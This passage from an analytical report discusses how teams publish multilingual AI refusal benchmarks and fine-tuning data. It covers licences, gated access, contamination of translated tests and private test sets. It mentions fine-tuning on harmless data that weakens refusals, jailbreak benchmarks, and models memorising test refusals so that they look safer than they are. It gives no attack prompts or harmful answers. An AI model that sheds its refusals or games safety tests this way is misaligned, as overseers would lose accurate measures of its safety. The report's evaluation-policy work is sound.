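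Government advice has the same weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency did recommend building the capacity to monitor the risks and act as models improved, but its advice came before most of the growth in models without refusals.

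### What the two teams say about risk

Hawkins and colleagues name only benefits in their impact statement and do not discuss misuse. The omission does not make the release dangerous. They kept to the less risky materials, and the few model answers printed in the paper stop after a phrase or two. But a reader cannot tell whether the team judged the risk to be small or did not consider it.

A fuller statement can be short. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing misuse, and the table shows them applied to two kinds of material.

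| Step | Translated test prompts | Weakened adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone seeks harmful help in Danish | Someone runs a model that refuses less |
| Existing risk | Free translation; older prompt lists | Thousands of models without refusals |
| Existing defences | Refusals and filters in hosted products | Removal by the platform, which leaves copies |
| Evidence of added risk | None reported by the Oxford team | None reported by the Purdue team |
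| Ease of new defences | Developers can test with the same prompts | Nobody can recall a downloaded file |
| Main uncertainty | How many people the prompts would help | How many people would not have found another model |

Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those studies mostly warned of risks without showing that open models increased them, whereas the Oxford statement leaves risk out. Kapoor and colleagues say the steps do not weigh the benefits of openness against the risk and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

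Nikkumbh and colleagues address the risk in their ethics statement. They say they wrote no new prompts for getting round safeguards and took all the harmful prompts from two public benchmarks. They argue that the defensive value of their findings outweighs the risk "because the recipe is the default use of an open model". In other words, thousands of people already fine-tune models on harmless data, so describing the effect teaches attackers little and warns everyone else.

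This is a good argument for publishing the findings and the method. The harmful answers and the weakened adapters are products of the recipe, and publishing them needs a separate justification. One reason to publish the answers is that outsiders need them to check the guard's verdicts, and the guard turned out to overstate the rise in harm. But this benefits people who study safety tests, and the team could have sent them the files on request.

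The argument also depends on the size of the model. Tiny Aya is small, and a criminal is unlikely to learn much from its short answers that a search engine would not provide. A team that ran the same experiment on a far more capable model could describe the recipe in the same words, but its files of harmful answers might contain instructions that work.

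## Licences, gates and withheld test sets

A team that hesitates to publish its data can share it under conditions. These can discourage misuse and reduce contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Contamination makes a model's score misleading because the model may have learned those items.

The table compares six forms of access. SomaliBench tests refusals in English and Somali, and CompositeHarm tests them in English and five Indian languages. AILuminate and the Jailbreak Benchmark come from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that tests AI systems.

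| Form of access | Example | Who can get the data | How the holder enforces the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | MultiJail, Aya Dataset | Anyone | Copyright law, for credit and notices only |
| Non-commercial licence | SomaliBench | Non-commercial users | Copyright law |
| Gated download | SORRY-Bench | Anyone who accepts an agreement | A contract with each user |
| Release on request | CompositeHarm | People whose request an author grants | Refusing requests |
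| Practice set and private official set | AILuminate | Anyone, for the practice set only | Keeping the official set secret |
| Withheld material | MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark | Authorised auditors and researchers | Controlled access |

### Open and non-commercial licences

MultiJail has an MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *damo-nlp-sg/multilingual-safety-for-llms*, an entry in an index of open-source projects. This licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the material without asking permission, as long as they keep the copyright notice. SEACrowd, a group that collects South-East Asian language data, offers a ten-language version of Singh and colleagues' Aya Dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is similar but adds protection against patent claims.

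Such a licence prevents almost nothing, so the holder has little to enforce. The original team also loses control of the dataset. For example, if a native speaker finds a mistranslated prompt, the team can correct its own file but not other people's copies.

Most open safety datasets have permissive terms. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 datasets that anyone could download by December 2024. Of these, 58 had an MIT licence and 23 had an Apache licence. Another 43 had a Creative Commons attribution licence, which requires users to give credit, and 15 of those also barred commercial use. Only two had custom terms, and 15 had no stated licence.

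*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reports that four open models refused 83% to 100% of harmful prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. The benchmark has a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use (CC BY-NC 4.0) and a notice about responsible use. A company that wants to sell a Somali assistant needs such a test, but it may have to ask permission or take legal advice before running it. A criminal can ignore the licence, and the rights holder would struggle to detect unlicensed use by either, because testing a model leaves no trace in it.

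The SomaliBench team also kept the models' raw answers on its own computers and published only refusal rates, summaries and statistics on how well the judges agreed. This precaution probably does more to prevent harm, but it means outsiders cannot check the judges' labels against the answers.

Models can have non-commercial licences too. Nikkumbh and colleagues list Tiny Aya Global's licence as CC BY-NC, so the business in their customer-support example would need separate permission from the model's owner. Anyone who wanted to sell a product built with one of the Purdue adapters would also need that permission, because an adapter works only with the original model.

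### Reading the SORRY-Bench agreement

Xie and colleagues put SORRY-Bench behind a gate because it covers more topics, in finer detail, than the many similar sets of harmful prompts that they acknowledge were already public. They also restricted access to their collection of human judgements, which worried them more because it includes many unsafe model answers that criminals might use.

Users must accept the agreement on the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset* (2025) before they get the prompts. The agreement allows research and commercial use, so a company may test its product without the doubt that a non-commercial licence creates. It is otherwise much stricter than an open licence.

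The licence forbids users to distribute, copy, disclose, host or otherwise transfer the dataset to any third party. Taken literally, "disclose" would cover sending a prompt from the dataset to a model through a company's online service. But the licence exists to let people evaluate models, so the clause is presumably meant for people who republish the file. It helps keep the complete set away from scrapers that collect training text, but it also prevents a university group from putting a corrected copy online.

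The creators can require users to delete all their copies at any time and confirm the deletion in writing. They can also end the agreement "for any reason or for no reason". An open licence would not let them recall the data this way. But the creators cannot inspect users' computers, and the page recorded 1,129 downloads in one month, so a recall could mean writing to hundreds of people and trusting their replies. Honest researchers could also lose the right to keep the data behind their own published results.

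Users may not train models on the dataset "for any harmful purpose". This rules out training a model to answer the prompts, but it does not clearly rule out training one to refuse them, because that purpose is protective. The clause therefore does little to prevent contamination, since the test would be useless for a model trained to refuse its prompts.

All these terms depend on users keeping their word. Someone who accepts them under a false name and then breaks them is unlikely to be caught. Part of the test is also public despite the gate, because Xie and colleagues print 44 of the 440 prompts in their paper, one from each topic.

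### Which terms cover the Oxford translation?

Hawkins and colleagues describe SORRY-Bench-Multilingual as an extension of SORRY-Bench and give a web address for downloading it. They don't mention a licence, access conditions or permission from SORRY-Bench's creators in either the paper or their conference abstract. This is not evidence of a breach, since the download page may have its own terms and the creators could have given permission privately.

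The agreement has no terms on translations or other adapted versions, so it is unclear whether the ban on transfers covers them. It may, because a translation contains the same 440 requests, which anyone can turn back into English. The creators' gated files also already included their own five translations, which gives some support to the view that translations are part of the protected dataset. But the ban may apply only to the files the creators supplied, and the Oxford prompts are new text from Google Translate and native reviewers. A short public statement from either team would resolve this.

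Until then, other users face some uncertainty. If a Danish company built its safety checks on the Oxford prompts and SORRY-Bench's creators later asked users to delete their copies, the company would not know whether the request applied to the Danish version.

The same question arises for other derived datasets, such as CASE-Bench, which combines 450 SORRY-Bench prompts with descriptions of a safe and an unsafe context. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists the dataset's licence as "unknown", though again this may be only a gap in the records.

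Missing licence tags are also common outside safety research. In August 2026, one user scanned 4,893 datasets in Indian languages on Hugging Face and found that 65% had no licence tag (*65% of 4,893 Indic-language datasets declare no license*, 2026). These datasets accounted for 46.1% of downloads. Some may state their licence terms in the description, where an automatic check of the tags will not find them.

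### Dolly, Gemini and the training rows

SORRY-Bench's terms do not affect the Oxford training rows, but Dolly's and Gemini's might. The *Databricks Dolly 15k* page on AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset portal, gives Dolly's licence as CC BY-SA 3.0. This licence allows commercial use and requires credit. Its share-alike condition requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence or a compatible one.

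Whether that condition applies depends on how closely Gemini's rows follow the Dolly examples. Copyright protects wording more than ideas, so a new question in Dolly's style is probably not an adaptation, but a row that keeps most of a Dolly answer probably is. A row-by-row comparison of the two datasets would show how many rows are that close, but nobody has published one.

Even direct translations of Dolly can have a different licence. The Aya Open Science Initiative's test suite includes Dolly prompts translated into 101 languages, but it is listed under Apache 2.0, which has no share-alike condition. The initiative may have had separate permission or interpreted the law differently, but someone who read only the suite's licence would not learn about Dolly's share-alike condition.

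Gemini wrote and translated the rows, so Google's terms for its customers matter too. AI companies commonly restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. The Oxford team fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, which come from Google's competitors, but a safety experiment on small models is very different from building a rival product. A company that trained a commercial chatbot on the rows might find its use harder to defend. It is also unclear whether Google's terms with its customer would bind someone who only downloaded the rows. Hawkins and colleagues do not discuss these terms in the paper.

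Even a clear copyright licence may have little force over rows that Gemini wrote, because text written entirely by a machine has no copyright protection in the United States. A contract that users accept before downloading, like SORRY-Bench's, depends less on copyright.

### How translated tests inherit contamination

Contamination can make a refusal test misleading. If a model's training data pairs the test prompts with refusals, the model may learn to refuse those prompts reliably and still answer new requests on the same topics.

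Published safety material does end up in training data. According to Alex Turner's post on the AI Alignment Forum, Anthropic disclosed that about 250,000 transcripts from one of its safety papers had been scraped from the web and included in the training data for its Claude 4 models. These were transcripts rather than test prompts, but prompts on a public page can be scraped in the same way.

Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so the Frontier Model Forum warns that if the English data is contaminated, the translations are probably contaminated indirectly. For example, a model that has learned to refuse an English prompt may recognise the same request in Danish. The translated prompts can also enter the training data directly. This is hard to detect, since searching the training data for an English sentence will not find its Danish version.

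Suppose a model has learned to refuse a share k of the English test prompts, and these refusals carry over to the Danish versions in a share t of cases. If c is its compliance rate on new Danish requests, the test gives

m = (1 − kt)·c.

With invented values of k = 0.8, t = 0.5 and c = 30%, the measured rate in Danish is 18%. If the model's true rate in English is also 30%, its measured rate there is only 6%, because all the learned refusals apply. The model would appear safer in English than in Danish when it is not. Such contamination would not explain the Oxford results, where compliance before fine-tuning was usually higher in English, though it could have made that difference look smaller.

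Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning does not remove the problem, because the measured rate can rise by the same amount whether or not true compliance changes. Measured Danish compliance would rise from 18% to 30% if training on harmless rows erased only the memorised refusals and left the model's responses to new requests unchanged. It would rise by the same amount if the memorised refusals survived and true compliance rose from 30% to 50%.

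SORRY-Bench went online in June 2024, before Gemma 3 and Qwen3 came out in 2025, so contamination was possible in the Oxford experiment. Hawkins and colleagues did not test for it. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset could become contaminated, but were unsure whether this would be as serious for safety tests as it already was for capability tests.

Reusing older prompts spreads the problem, because one contaminated English prompt can affect several tests. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their items from earlier ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023.

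Keeping a translation private offers limited protection if the original is public. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents CompositeHarm, which consists of 280 prompts from two older English datasets and their translations. The dataset is available "upon reasonable request" from one of the authors. This keeps the Kannada and Gujarati versions away from scrapers and lets the author turn down suspicious requests, but a model may still have learned the English originals. The arrangement is also fragile, because the paper does not define a reasonable request and access depends on one person answering email. The paper sets no limits on what recipients may do with the file.

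### Versions, refreshes and private sets

Gating reduces contamination by keeping out automated scrapers, but a single republished copy can undo it. Developers of tests have three further remedies.

Version labels show readers whether two scores come from the same set of prompts. SORRY-Bench originally had 450 prompts, but in March 2025 it dropped the ten about impersonation because the topic was poorly defined and most models more or less complied. CASE-Bench uses the 450-prompt version, while the Oxford translation matches the 440-prompt version. A model that answers all ten removed prompts and 30% of the rest would score 31.6% on the old version and 30% on the new one. Removing the topic does not address contamination of the remaining prompts.

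The Frontier Model Forum recommends refreshing tests by regularly replacing their prompts. New prompts cannot be in the training data of existing models. But every refresh of SORRY-Bench-Multilingual would need another full review by native speakers. Scores from the old and new sets also would not be directly comparable unless someone ran both sets on the same models for a time.

Saturation may be another reason to refresh the English original. A Stanford database marks Xie and colleagues' benchmark as saturated, which usually means a test no longer separates models well. This one still separates small models, since the three smallest in the Oxford experiment started with English compliance rates between 30% and 83%.

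A private test set offers the strongest protection. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how AILuminate, MLCommons' main safety test, divides more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official one. Developers can prepare with the practice prompts, but their grade comes from prompts they have not seen. A model that does far better on the practice set than on the official one has probably learned the practice prompts.

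A private set is easier to protect than a gated one because outsiders never receive the file. The protection is still incomplete, because to test a model that runs on a company's servers, MLCommons has to send the prompts there and rely on the company not to keep them.

Withholding the official test set mainly disadvantages small teams, which can't run it themselves. Native speakers outside the organisation also can't check it for bad translations. The Frontier Model Forum lists only English, Chinese and French for AILuminate, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned, so a developer working in Danish or Tagalog would still need public prompts.

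Xie and colleagues suggest adding a private portion to SORRY-Bench in the future. It would need new prompts, because the existing ones are already in circulation. It would also need to be fairly large. At a compliance rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way with 220 prompts and about 4 with 440.

### What MLCommons withholds and why

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark measures how well models withstand known techniques for getting round refusals. Maple and colleagues publish the scoring rules, the automatic judge's error rates, an overall grade for each of the eight models tested, and results for each kind of harm pooled across the models. They withhold the attack prompts, the code, the judge's exact configuration and each model's results for each kind of harm.

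They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. This is stricter than weighing expected harms and benefits. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models.

Child-safety experts persuaded Maple and colleagues that more openness would be useful for another sensitive topic, child sexual exploitation. Results for individual models could help organisations that respond to such abuse. The team expects to publish these results in a later version if it can also report margins of error. It could not do so this time because the judge made too many errors and there were only 24 original prompts for each kind of harm.

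Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the withheld evidence under controlled conditions, which allows some scrutiny without a public download. Maple and colleagues mention one such review so far, in which a member organisation examined how the attacks were implemented. Reviewers from outside the consortium would be more convincing. People without access have to trust MLCommons to report its results correctly and choose suitable reviewers.

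Xie and colleagues discuss both misuse and contamination in the appendix to SORRY-Bench, so Maple and colleagues are too harsh in criticising the paper for gating its dataset without weighing the release against misuse and gaming. A fairer criticism would be that the dataset's access agreement does not address contamination, since it leaves room for training on the prompts for a protective purpose.

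The Oxford prompts are plain requests with no reusable technique, so the case for withholding them is much weaker than for attack prompts. A worst-case rule might still apply to a few topics. One of SORRY-Bench's 44 topics covers making drugs, bombs, and biological and nuclear weapons, and another covers crimes against children. Withholding both would remove 20 prompts per language and leave 420, but developers would then have no public test for some of the most serious harms.

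### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 advice covers tests of whether a model could help someone carry out advanced cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Forum recommends that developers keep these tests private in every language, a practice it describes as increasingly standard, but still publish their methods and aggregate results.

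The Forum gives several reasons for secrecy. The table shows how far they apply to the two Oxford datasets.

| Reason for secrecy | Weapons and cyber tests | Oxford test prompts | Harmless training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items may contain details that help an attacker | Yes | Hardly, as they are requests without answers | No |
| Export controls may limit who can see the items | Yes | Unlikely | No |
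| Translators and translation services may leak the items | Yes | Yes, but with little harm | Nothing sensitive to leak |
| Models may learn the test items | Yes | Yes | Not in the usual sense |

Contamination means something different for training rows, because researchers publish them for others to train on. But a developer who included the Oxford rows in a new model's original training would still affect later experiments. The model would already assign high probability to the answers, so fine-tuning on them would change it less. Fraser and colleagues' finding that models lose few refusals when fine-tuned on their own answers suggests that this model would also lose fewer. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that its refusals were more robust. To check, the researcher could compare the probabilities the model assigns to the published answers with those it assigns to newly written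 answers of the same kind.

The Forum's case for secrecy therefore does not justify restricting the training rows. Its advice on documentation is more relevant. It proposes a standard datasheet stating the threat a test addresses, the baseline for comparison, the cultural assumptions and any limits on handling. A similar sheet for Multilingual-Benign-Tune could give the licence, the roles of Dolly and Gemini, the different instruction for Hindi and the error rate in each language. It should also warn about weakened refusals. Much of this is in the paper, but people who download only the data may never read it.

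The Forum lists common disclosure rules as work still to be done, so the companies it represents apparently had no shared standard by July 2026. Practice at major conferences is uneven. In their ICLR 2025 paper, Xie and colleagues state that they checked the data licences and accept responsibility for any violation. The CompositeHarm paper, which has a 2026 copyright notice from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, offers its data only on request. The Oxford paper, published at ICML 2026, includes an impact statement but no licence terms. MLCommons has contributed to work on responsible disclosure for a planned international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8.
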